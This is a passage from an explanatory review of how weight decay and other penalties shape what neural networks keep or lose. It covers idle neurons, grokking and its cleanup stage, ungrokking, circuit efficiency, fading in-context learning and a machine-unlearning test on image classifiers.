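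The networks had trained only on addition, so the neurons that returned joined a computation that already worked. To test whether idle neurons help a network learn something new, Sager and colleagues retrained the networks on other operations. They compared ordinary networks, the same networks without their idle neurons, and networks whose signals they had equalized from the start. Removing the idle neurons left accuracy on addition at 99.6%. The table gives the average number of epochs to reach 90% accuracy on the new operation.

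| New operation (modulo 31) | Ordinary network | Idle neurons removed | Equalized network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| b − a | 528 | 1,020 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
| a + b + 7 | 204 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |
| a + b, with the answers relabelled | 560 | 452 | 464 | 1,308 |
| a × b | 1,940 | 2,324 | 1,988 | 1,148 |

Subtraction uses the same angles as addition but combines them differently, so the network needs new first-layer neurons. Without the idle neurons, the network took nearly twice as long to learn subtraction. Adding 7 or relabelling the answers changes only how the network reads out the sum, and the idle neurons gave no advantage for those tasks. Multiplication doesn't use these angles, and every network that had learned addition learned multiplication more slowly than an untrained one.

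The idle neurons were therefore reusable capacity. The experiment doesn't show that anything they once held came back, because subtraction was new to these networks. Testing for relearning would require an ability that the network had learned and lost. Removing the neurons took away both their capacity and their remaining weights, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Giving the neurons fresh random weights instead would separate them. If the network then learned subtraction just as fast, the old weights had contributed nothing. Sager and colleagues report no such test.

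### When idle neurons don't help

In networks that train for a very long time, idle neurons often accompany a loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, repeating the sequence for up to 48 rounds with a weight decay of 0.1. After each round, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which wasn't in the sequence. At first, further rounds helped most models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model began to learn it less efficiently. The declines were small and began later in larger models.

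In one layer of the 53-million-weight model, over 95% of the neurons became nearly inactive. If inactive neurons could always be reused, this model should have had plenty of capacity to learn Vietnamese. But inactivity can't fully explain the decline in plasticity, because the 12-million-weight model lost the most plasticity even though its share of inactive neurons stopped rising after the fifth round.

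The two studies probably disagree partly because they count different things. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted neurons that barely respond to any input, whereas Sager and colleagues counted neurons with small outgoing weights, which may still respond. *SingularClip* (2026) explains that gradients vanish on neurons that almost never respond, so their weights stagnate. A neuron that responds but has little influence still gets a gradient for its outgoing weights, so training can restore its influence.

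*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) proposes pulling weights towards their starting values instead of zero, so that weights the current task doesn't need become ready for the next one. Given enough time, an idle circuit under this penalty would come to resemble one in a never-trained baseline. That would help the network learn something new, but it would lose its advantage in relearning the old ability.

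### Weight decay and later learning in language models

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* tests whether stronger decay in the main training run helps a model learn afterwards. The researchers trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different values of λ under AdamW, then fine-tuned them on twelve tasks. They also varied the length of training, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. The table shows which λ gave the lowest loss on unseen text before fine-tuning and which gave the best average performance on six reasoning tasks afterwards.

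| Model | Tokens per weight | Best λ before fine-tuning | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

After fine-tuning, the best weight decay (λ) was always above the usual 0.1. In the longest run, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly worsened the loss before fine-tuning, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did noticeably better afterwards. Even λ = 1.0, with a loss of 2.706, did better than 0.1 on the reasoning tasks.

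These optima are rough because the researchers tried only three values on the largest model and four in the longest run. The highest value they tried on the shorter OLMo-2 run was 1.0, so the optimum for that run could be higher. But stronger decay kept its advantage when they varied the learning rates and the fine-tuning settings, and because the runs they compared differed only in λ, the decay must have caused this advantage.

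The shorter OLMo-2 run lasted about 14,300 steps, which gives the usual decay little time to shrink idle weights. With the run's peak learning rate of 0.0004 and its schedule, a weight that was idle from the start would keep about 73% of its size at λ = 0.1, but only 4% at λ = 1.0. In a run seven times as long, a weaker decay can shrink idle weights by the same amount, which may be one reason the best value of λ was lower there.

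Spare neurons probably don't explain the improvement. These models were trained with AdamW, which left fewer than 1% of neurons nearly unused in Sager and colleagues' language model, although at a λ of only 0.1. The researchers didn't count idle neurons in these models, but they did find a simplification in attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another. Attention compares words through a product of two weight matrices. With λ = 1.0, the product's effective rank, the number of independent directions it mainly used, was about half what it had been with little decay. As with the gains, an L2 penalty on both matrices acts like an L1 penalty on the strength of each direction in their product, so it can remove the weak ones.

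Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between the model's loss on its training text and on unseen text, which suggests that the model retained less detail from its training. Either change could make a model easier to retrain, but the researchers describe the evidence for these mechanisms as correlational. The more adaptable models also sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning, so stronger decay may make those abilities easier to lose.

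### Freed capacity and saved energy

An animal that stops maintaining an eye can use the energy for any other purpose, but a network gets no such saving from an idle neuron. When one circuit shrinks, the weight decay penalty on the others stays the same, so it is no easier for them to grow. The computer also performs the same multiplications for an idle neuron as for an active one, unless an engineer deletes the idle neuron.

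What the network gains from an idle neuron is more like space than energy. Another function can take over the neuron, much as vibration sensors occupy part of a cavefish's empty eye region. Space is less flexible than energy. The idle neurons in the addition networks helped greatly with subtraction, which needed new neurons in that layer, but not with adding 7, which needed none there.

*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network with something closer to an energy supply. Its neurons receive a "nutrient" that flows back from the outputs, and those that receive too little die. A dormant neuron wakes when the amount it could expect to receive reaches its layer's average. Once awake, it typically gets about a tenth of the expected amount, and between 36% and 58% of woken neurons are below the death threshold again when their protection period ends.

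Reusing an idle neuron also makes the old ability harder to recover, because the network has to overwrite the neuron's weights. A cavefish, by contrast, can use the energy it saves without changing its eye genes.

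## A network that sheds its memorized answers

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a network that had grokked, meaning it had gone from memorizing answers to using a general rule. They found that the network sheds its memorized answers in a late stage, which they called cleanup and attributed to weight decay. This is one of the clearest reported cases of a penalty removing something a network had learned.

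Memorized answers stay correct for the training examples, but they become redundant once the network has learned the rule. In this they differ from a cavefish's eyes, which become useless.

### How the network adds

The task was addition modulo 113, and the network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network was a transformer, the type behind most language models, with one layer and 512 neurons.

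Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network adds. It represents each number as an angle, like the hand of a clock with 113 hours, and adds the angles. It uses several such clocks at once, each with its own frequency k, and adding 1 turns a clock's hand by k/113 of a full turn. The network in the main run used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

To choose an answer to a + b, the network gives every candidate c a score that is close to a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of

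cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. One clock alone would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn. If the cosines from all five clocks are added with equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and that wrong answer scores 1.4.

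Experiments that deleted parts of the network's computation support this account. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every frequency except the five from the outputs, the loss fell by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions of neuron activity that carry the five frequencies (a sine and a cosine for each), the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

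### Measuring the rule and the memory separately

The rule and the memorized answers agree on the training pairs, so training accuracy can't tell them apart. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures that can:

- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the outputs. It falls as the rule starts to work.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are missing. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so they should be spread over many frequencies, and losing five should hardly affect them. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network relies on memory.

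| Stage | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The sum of squared weights fell during circuit formation and then more steeply during cleanup. Four other runs that differed only in their random starting point went through the same stages. All finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400 but reached the later stages at different times. The timing also depends on the settings. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a transformer on the same task had memorized its training pairs by about step 800 and answered every unseen pair correctly at step 1,939.

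Accuracy on unseen pairs jumps suddenly, but the underlying change is gradual. The network had learned the rule well before the jump, but the rest of its output masked it. Excluded loss also rose throughout circuit formation, so the network was already relying less on its memorized answers for thousands of epochs before cleanup began. Cleanup seems to be the end of this long decline, when the memorized answers become too weak to cause errors on unseen pairs.

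### Whether decay is fast enough

Nanda and colleagues used AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, so decay multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step. Each step used all the training pairs, so one epoch was one step. Over the 4,600 epochs of cleanup, an unused weight would shrink to 0.999^4600, or about 1%, of its original size. A circuit that multiplies two such weights would fall to about 0.01% of its original strength. Decay is easily fast enough to account for the cleanup.

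The same arithmetic shows that the loss gradient must have kept rebuilding the memorizing weights during the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation. Without those updates, weight decay would have shrunk them to 0.03% of their size, leaving almost nothing to clean up.

That support fades as the rule improves. The gradient from a training pair is roughly proportional to the probability the network still gives wrong answers. As the rule raises the probability of the correct answers, the gradient weakens for the memorizing weights too, while decay keeps removing the same fraction of them at each step. The rule survives because it reaches the same confidence with smaller weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) proves more generally that once a network has memorized its examples, training approximately minimizes the size of the weights while keeping the loss at zero.

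Runs with different amounts of decay provide another check. Nanda and colleagues report that grokking took around 3,000 epochs at a decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1, and 20,000 at 3. They probably swapped the first and last figures, because they write in the same passage that weaker decay makes grokking slower. If we swap them back, multiplying decay by epochs gives 6,000, 5,000 to 10,000, and 9,000. The total shrinkage needed for grokking is then similar at every decay strength, as expected if decay sets the pace.

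### Grokking without weight decay

When Nanda and colleagues trained without decay, the network never grokked. Excluded loss didn't rise either, which suggests that the rule never formed. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) reports that, across four families of tasks, all 24 runs with decay grokked and none of the 24 without it did. A little decay may not be enough. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalized at a decay of 1 but did at 5. This fits the argument in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) that decay acts as a threshold for forming the Fourier structure, the pattern of frequencies behind the rule.

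Some other forms of regularization can replace weight decay. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, produced grokking in all three runs when it switched off 20% of neurons, and in all three at 50%. An L1 penalty did not produce grokking at strengths of 1, 10 or 100. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this is because L1 favours using few neurons, while the rule needs many. The penalties may also have been too strong, as in Kouvaris and colleagues' gene networks, where an L1 penalty of 0.4 prevented any learning.

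Weight decay may be necessary in these experiments only because of rounding errors. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that once a network has memorized its examples, the gradient mostly scales the weights up, which makes the network more confident without changing any answer. Eventually the computer rounds the probability of the right answer to exactly 1, so much of the gradient becomes zero and learning stops. Weight decay prevents this by keeping the weights small.

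Prieto and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the exponential function that turns scores into probabilities with one that grows more slowly. Their networks then grokked without any weight decay, even though the overall size of the weights increased substantially. In another test, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales the weights, and the networks generalized without a long period of memorization first.

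In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) also produced grokking without weight decay. They started with weights eight times as large as usual and held their overall size constant during training. That constraint still puts pressure on unused circuits, because one circuit can grow only if others shrink. It resembles an animal's energy budget more closely than weight decay does, since shrinking an unused circuit leaves more room for the rest.

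So a network can learn the general rule without weight decay, but it is less clear whether it can also shed its memorized answers. In the runs by Prieto and colleagues, no penalty pulled the memorizing weights towards zero. High accuracy on unseen pairs shows only that the rule had more influence on the output than those weights did. The memorizing weights could have stayed at full size while the weights for the rule grew larger.

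### Removing decay after grokking

If decay only helps a network to reach the rule, the rule should survive when decay is removed. Xu tested this on a different task, in which a transformer outputs the number of brackets still open at each position in a string. Xu trained the network on 50 strings with a decay of 1, then continued training from a point after grokking, using four different amounts of decay.

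| Decay after grokking | Accuracy on unseen strings | Overall size of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.973 | 40.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 14.3 |

Removing decay lowered accuracy by only 0.009, although the weights grew to more than twice their size. The rule evidently doesn't need decay to hold it in place, at least over a run of this length. (The growth is what Prieto and colleagues' account predicts, since nothing now opposes the scaling.)

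The network may also have changed in other ways. A grokked network solves this task by attending equally to all earlier brackets, whereas a network that has only memorized attends to particular positions. Without decay, the grokked network's attention became somewhat less even. This could be the first sign of the old memorization returning, but the 50 training strings were still available to learn from, so any memorization could equally be new.

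*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen examples can fall substantially when training continues long after grokking. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) compares networks trained with and without weight decay to recognise handwritten digits. After 10 million steps, ten times as long as grokking had taken, accuracy had fallen much less with a decay of 0.01 than with none. Decay may therefore protect a learned rule over long runs, even if removing it does little harm at first.

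### Decay that destroys the rule

Very strong weight decay can remove the rule as well as the memorized answers. In *To Grok or Not to Grok* (2023), Doshi, Das and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 97, with random wrong answers for 35% of the training pairs. A network can fit those pairs only by memorizing them, because the rule gives a different answer. The networks had 500 neurons, each squaring its input.

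| Decay | Unseen pairs | Training pairs with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nearly all correct | nearly all memorized |
| 5 | nearly all correct | partly memorized |
| 15 | nearly all correct | network gives the correct answer instead |
| 20 | correct at first, then chance | correct answer at first, then chance |

With a learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 20 removes 20% of every weight at each step, 200 times the fraction in Nanda and colleagues' main run. The network still learned the rule, but then lost it even though training still rewarded using it. The overall size of its weights kept falling towards zero. This is like an organ that takes so much energy to maintain that selection removes it even though the animal still uses it.

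Doshi and colleagues offer only a rough explanation. Because each neuron squares its input, its effect on the output is a product of three weights, and the gradient for each weight depends on the other two. If all three halve, the gradient falls to about a quarter, but the effect of weight decay only halves. Past a certain point, decay outweighs the gradient, and the imbalance grows as the weights shrink. They saw the collapse only with optimizers like Adam, which rescale their steps, and it disappeared when they used ordinary ReLU neurons or the loss function that Nanda and colleagues used.

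Something similar can happen under plain gradient descent, though the evidence is weaker. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) covers 7,560 combinations of learning rate and L2 penalty for addition modulo 23. In some runs with strong penalties, training accuracy rose above 90% and later fell back below it. These runs include networks that had only memorized their answers, so the drop doesn't show that a general rule collapsed. In the experiments of Clauw and colleagues, weight decays of 10 and 50 prevented grokking.

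It is unclear whether collapse erases a rule. Shrinking every weight in Doshi and colleagues' network by the same fraction would leave its highest-scoring answer unchanged. But accuracy fell to chance, so either the weights shrank unevenly and lost the pattern, or the outputs became too small for the computer to represent. If nothing opposed it, decay of 20% per step would make the outputs that small within a few hundred steps, and the run lasted 2,000.

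### Whether the memorized answers are erased

The wrong answers in Doshi and colleagues' experiment also reveal leftover memories. At a weight decay of 5, deleting the neurons that carried the rule raised the network's accuracy on the wrong answers, without any retraining. The rule had been hiding some of these answers, much as a second set of weights can hide a learned fear. At a weight decay of 15, the same deletion brought back very few of them, though the memorized wrong answer still stood out slightly among the network's scores for a training pair.

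These traces are not quite leftovers, though, because training kept rewarding the wrong answers throughout. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 for 200,000 epochs at a decay of 0.1, with wrong answers for up to 80% of the training pairs. A weight that received no gradient would have shrunk to about two billionths of its size, but the networks still gave the wrong answers they had memorized. When they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron, accuracy on unseen pairs became nearly perfect, even at 80% wrong answers. The remaining frequencies retained most of the memorized answers.

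Selecting whole neurons separated the rule from the memorized answers much less well, because many neurons carried parts of both. *Reason to Rote* (2025) describes a closer connection between the two in a task that links two facts through an intermediate name. Removing that name from the network's internal signals damaged its memorized wrong answers as well as its correct ones. If memorized answers share weights with a rule the network still uses, decay can't shrink them separately, and new learning has to overwrite them.

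Most of the memorized answers in Nanda and colleagues' network were probably overwritten. By the end of training, a single frequency could account for most of the activity of 433 of the network's 512 neurons, so the rule had taken over most of the available space. Doshi and colleagues likewise describe decay as converting memorizing neurons into neurons that serve the rule. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) measures the effective rank of the input weights in transformers. The rank fell by about 60% from step 4,000 to the end of training in networks that grokked, but by only 15 to 23% in networks that memorized without generalizing. The measure can't distinguish a direction that has vanished from one that has only become very small.

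An idle neuron, one that responds to no training example, can keep its old pattern. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove for a simple network that such a neuron shrinks exponentially under decay while the direction of its input weights stays fixed. Neurons that remain active turn towards a few shared directions, which would overwrite their old patterns. Nanda and colleagues continued training their network to epoch 40,000, by which time an idle weight would have shrunk to about five trillionths of its size at the end of cleanup, so even a preserved pattern would be extremely faint.

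Judging from the weights, the memorized answers are therefore probably close to erased in this network. No published study seems to have run a relearning test with a never-trained baseline on answers lost in cleanup. The closest work, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025), is about deliberately making grokked networks forget chosen examples.

Such a test would take little compute. An experimenter could let a network memorize some wrong answers, correct them, and continue training with weight decay until the wrong answers were gone. The baseline would be a network that had learned the same rule without ever seeing those wrong answers. Both networks would then be trained on the wrong answers, and if they took equally long to learn them, the memory was erased. The experimenter could also teach the first network a new set of random wrong answers, to check whether its history had made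 it quicker at memorizing anything.

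## Working circuits that a penalty removes or preserves

In the cleanup stage of grokking, weight decay removes a network's memorized answers because a general rule gives the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay can also replace a general rule with memorized answers. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted when this would happen and then produced it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*.

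### Circuit efficiency

After a network has fitted its training examples, larger weights can still reduce the loss by scoring the right answers further above the wrong ones. Weight decay counteracts this by shrinking the weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high scores from small weights. Under an L2 penalty, we can think of efficiency as the score a circuit gives per unit of squared weight.

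Suppose one circuit needs a total squared weight of 400 to put the right answer 10 points ahead, and another needs 800. Shifting strength from the second circuit to the first leaves the scores unchanged and lowers the penalty. Training therefore weakens the second circuit, even though that circuit makes no mistakes.

Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one for the rule and one for memorized answers. Training adjusted only the strength of each table. When the rule was more efficient than the memorized answers but slower to learn, the simulation reproduced grokking. When the rule was less efficient, its strength never grew.

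### The critical dataset size

A general rule already gives the right answer for a new example, so adding examples doesn't make it more expensive. Memorized answers need more weight as examples accumulate. In an invented case, memorizing one answer takes 0.5 units of squared weight and the rule takes 400 units in total:

| Training examples | Squared weight to memorize them | Squared weight for the rule |
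|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 400 |
| 800 | 400 | 400 |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 400 |

If memorizing takes m units per example and the rule takes G, the two are equally expensive when mD = G, where D is the number of examples. The critical dataset size is therefore

D_crit = G/m,

or 800 here. Below it, the penalty favours memorizing, and above it, the rule. The strength of the penalty multiplies both sides of mD = G and cancels out. (Stronger decay also makes the network less confident, which reduces both costs, but the critical size stays the same if they fall in proportion.)

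Memorized answers can share weights, so the actual penalty needn't rise linearly with the number of examples. But the minimum penalty can't fall as examples are added. Any weights that fit 801 examples also fit the first 800, so their penalty can't be below the minimum for those 800.

To compare the weights needed for memorizing and for using the rule, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which leave no rule to learn, and others on datasets large enough for the rule to supply over 95% of the output. To reach a given score, the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others did not. The weight size needed varied a lot between runs, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some that used the rule, so the critical dataset size isn't the same for every network.

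Ordinary grokking runs also end with the solution that incurs a smaller penalty. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a real delay between memorizing and generalizing. In every run, the overall size of the weights was smaller when the network generalized than when it had just memorized. The median ratio was 0.42, which corresponds to a drop of about 82% in the sum of squared weights.

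### Losing a general rule

If the critical size is real, a network that has learned the rule should lose it when training continues on too few examples. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on all 12,769 sums modulo 113, the task Nanda and colleagues had studied. They then continued training on subsets of 390 to 1,494 of those sums.

With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell from 100% to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. With 800 to 1,000 sums, or 6 to 8% of the total, some runs settled at about 70% accuracy on the other sums, and with larger subsets the network mostly kept the rule. Changing the strength of weight decay barely affected these results. Ungrokking also occurred on nine other tasks, and in most of them the critical size again didn't depend on the strength of decay.

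Unlike in ordinary catastrophic forgetting, the network saw no new examples, and the rule still gave the correct answer for every remaining sum. Both circuits fitted the training data, and the one that did so with less total squared weight replaced the other.

The result for decay strength is weaker evidence for efficiency theory than it looks. The theory predicts that the strength shouldn't matter, but it also wouldn't matter if decay played no part in the loss. Continuing training on a small subset without decay would help separate these explanations. The late collapse in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, for instance, happened without decay, on the original training data.

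Networks can also learn a rule without weight decay, as Prieto and colleagues' networks did. Varma and colleagues concede that this makes their theory incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) say that their experiments refute the link between grokking and weight decay. Their networks generalized without decay while the weights grew. But those networks were learning from the output probabilities of a network that already knew the rule for a different modulus. Without these probabilities or weight decay, the networks had not generalized after 15,000 steps.

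A network's starting weights also affect whether it has the rule at the end of training. Varma and colleagues found that a network starting from random weights had to train on about 2,000 sums to reach 70% accuracy on the rest, while networks that already had the rule could keep that accuracy when trained on less than half as many. On small subsets, the networks that started with the rule also ended with a lower training loss. Training from random weights had evidently missed a better solution, so a penalty can favour the lower-penalty circuit only if training finds it.

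### Whether the losing circuit vanishes

Varma and colleagues also worked out whether the less efficient circuit should disappear completely or only weaken. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, where κ is roughly the number of layers. If a circuit needs a squared weight of P² at strength 1, then at strength w it needs

w^(2/κ) P².

For circuits that give identical scores on the training data, they proved that the result depends on κ:

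- If κ is 2 or more, the lowest total loss leaves every circuit except the most efficient at a strength of exactly zero.
- If κ is below 2, every circuit survives, with a strength proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

When κ is above 2, doubling a circuit's strength takes less than double the squared weight, so the penalty is smallest when one circuit has all the strength. Doubling takes more than double the squared weight when κ is below 2, and spreading the strength across circuits then lowers the penalty. With κ = 1, a circuit whose P is twice as large keeps a quarter of the other's strength. At κ = 2, the penalty acts like an L1 penalty on the circuit's strength, as it did on the product of two multipliers in Sager and colleagues' networks.

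Most networks have enough layers for the theorem to predict complete removal, but the trained networks looked more like the mixed case. As the dataset grew, the ratio of the rule's score to the memorized score rose smoothly across six orders of magnitude. Real circuits share weights, which the theorem doesn't account for, and the method for separating the two scores tends to count some memorized output as the rule's. So the theorem doesn't settle whether ungrokking erases the rule.

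Varma and colleagues don't report whether, once the missing sums are restored, their network learns them faster than an untrained one. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who took networks that had learned addition or subtraction modulo 113 and trained them on the same operation modulo 107. The networks learned the new modulus without the usual delay, but almost immediately lost the old one. Part of the old circuit was evidently reusable, but the experiment doesn't show how quickly the networks would have relearned the operation modulo 113.

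### In-context learning that fades

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights. Memorized answers can also displace this ability, called in-context learning. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied it in 12-layer transformers that learned to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one, and three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled image. Every character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorize the labels of all 1,600 characters.

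Singh and colleagues told the two strategies apart by testing the network on prompts that labelled characters 0 or 1 at random, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose early in training, then declined towards chance over tens of millions of steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study of the same task had missed the decline because it stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked.

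This is roughly the reverse of grokking, because a general ability gives way to memorization. Adding an L2 penalty prevented the decline for as long as the experiments ran, and the memorized labels faded instead. Singh and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs smaller weights than memorization does. That fits efficiency theory, since copying from the prompt takes no extra weight when there are more characters to label. But when the penalty's strength was above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, and memorized labels didn't replace it. A strong enough penalty can remove a circuit even when no circuit with smaller weights can replace it, as in the collapse that Doshi and colleagues saw.

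Efficiency doesn't explain why the ability fades when there is no penalty. Singh and colleagues suggest that attention matches images imperfectly, so memorized labels eventually give a lower loss. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) describe a similar trade-off in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers to infer linear relationships, drawn from a fixed set, from noisy examples. With sets of intermediate size, the transformers first used a method that works for any linear relationship, then specialized in the ones in the set. The specialized solution was more accurate on the training data but more complex, and Carroll and colleagues argue that accuracy matters more relative to simplicity as training goes on.

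### Which weights the penalty acts on

A penalty can also cause in-context learning to fade. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, trained a one-layer transformer on a similar task, and analysed a simplified version where attention does the in-context learning and a separate feed-forward network memorizes. Once in-context learning has appeared, the loss in the simplified version is approximately

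c·e^(−w) + λw²/2,

where w is the strength of in-context learning and λ is the penalty on it. The factor c is about 1 before the network has memorized anything, and shrinks towards zero as it memorizes. The loss is lowest where c·e^(−w) = λw. With λ = 0.001, the best strength is

| c | Best w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 |

As memory improves, in-context learning has less to contribute, and the penalty gradually removes it. Without a penalty, w keeps growing slowly and in-context learning doesn't fade. In the simulations that showed fading, the penalty on attention was 10 million times as strong as the penalty on the memorizing weights, so even very inefficient memorization incurred almost no penalty.

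The 2023 experiments also tested penalties on only some of the weights. The table combines the results from both studies.

| Penalty acts on | In-context learning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, up to 0.0001 | persists at the higher strengths | Singh and colleagues |
| All weights, above 0.0001 | fades | Singh and colleagues |
| Only feed-forward or image-processing layers | fades less or persists | Singh and colleagues |
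| Only attention layers | fades | Singh and colleagues |
| Mainly attention | fades | Nguyen and Reddy |
| No weights | fades | Singh and colleagues |
| No weights | persists | Nguyen and Reddy |

A penalty therefore favours whichever circuit gives the same answers at a lower penalty, whether or not that circuit is general. Which circuit that is depends on the amount of data and on which weights the penalty covers. For example, a penalty on the memorizing layers protected in-context learning, but one on attention didn't.

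The two studies' findings differ on training without a penalty, probably because Nguyen and Reddy's simplified version adds the contributions of memory and attention, so neither reduces the capacity available to the other. In the 2023 experiments, wider networks lost in-context learning more slowly, which suggests that the two strategies were competing for capacity.

### What survives after the ability fades

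Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, looked for what remained of in-context learning in two-layer, attention-only transformers. They reproduced the fading with 12,800 character classes and two labelled images per prompt. In the hybrid strategy that took over, the network had memorized each character's label but could give it only if the label appeared in the prompt.

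The original in-context strategy needs both layers. First-layer heads link each label to the image before it, and second-layer heads find the label whose image matches the new one and copy it. When the ability faded, the second-layer heads kept copying labels as part of the hybrid strategy. The first-layer heads changed so that each label's position attended mainly to itself instead of to the image before it.

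Swapping weights between stages of training confirmed this. Putting the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network hardly changed their behaviour, except in versions from the very start of training. Freezing the first layer at any stage stopped the shift from one strategy to the other. The second layer, like the singing neurons of silent crickets, probably survived because it was still used, in this case by the new strategy. This explanation can't cover every case, since *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that a strategy fades similarly in a one-layer transformer, where these second-layer heads can't form.

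The follow-up also comes closest to a relearning test. Singh and colleagues trained networks on prompts whose labels kept changing, so that only in-context learning would work. A network that started from scratch got stuck for a long time. Another network learned quickly with its second layer and output weights fixed at their values from the end of the earlier run, after in-context learning had faded. Those weights were therefore still usable for in-context learning, which suggests that the ability was dormant. But the experiment reused only part of the network that had lost the ability, and nobody retrained the whole of it.

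Some of the head start may have come from something other than the lost ability. Singh and colleagues repeated the transplant with second layers from a network that had learned only the hybrid strategy. These also made in-context learning possible, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Later ones had apparently become too specialized. The second layer from the end of the original run still worked, perhaps because in-context learning had left a trace in it, or because the original training data had kept it more flexible.

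In-context learning may not return in ordinary training even when its parts are still usable. When Singh and colleagues gave networks with a fully formed hybrid strategy prompts that either strategy could solve, in-context learning didn't appear. The hybrid strategy already gave the right answers, so in-context learning could improve little. Changing the data can favour in-context learning without adding a penalty. When one of the labelled images in each prompt was identical to the unlabelled one, which makes matching easier, in-context learning appeared and persisted.

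In one variant with feed-forward layers and only five images per character, in-context learning faded and later returned during the same run, with no change in the training data. It isn't clear whether anything left from the first time helped it return, because there was no comparison with a never-trained network.

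## Image classifiers that stop seeing some training examples

Nobody seems to have run a relearning test on the answers a network loses during grokking, but Siddiqui and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers. They trained a network on a set of images, withdrew some of them, and continued training on the rest with an L2 penalty. They then trained briefly without the penalty to see whether the right answers for the withdrawn images came back. They were studying machine unlearning, the attempt to make a network forget particular data, for instance because someone has asked a company to delete it. Their experiment is also the most direct test so far of whether a penalty erases a memory or only shrinks it.

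### How the test worked

Siddiqui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier with 18 layers and about 11 million weights. They trained it for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, then removed 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs.

The researchers picked atypical airplanes, using published scores for how consistently networks label each image correctly. Typical airplanes would not have suited this test, because a network usually recognises them whether or not it trained on them. The baseline, a network trained from scratch on the other 49,500 images, labelled nearly all typical airplanes correctly but only about 50% of the atypical ones. The original network labelled essentially all of the atypical ones correctly, so about 50 percentage points of its accuracy on them depended on having trained on those images.

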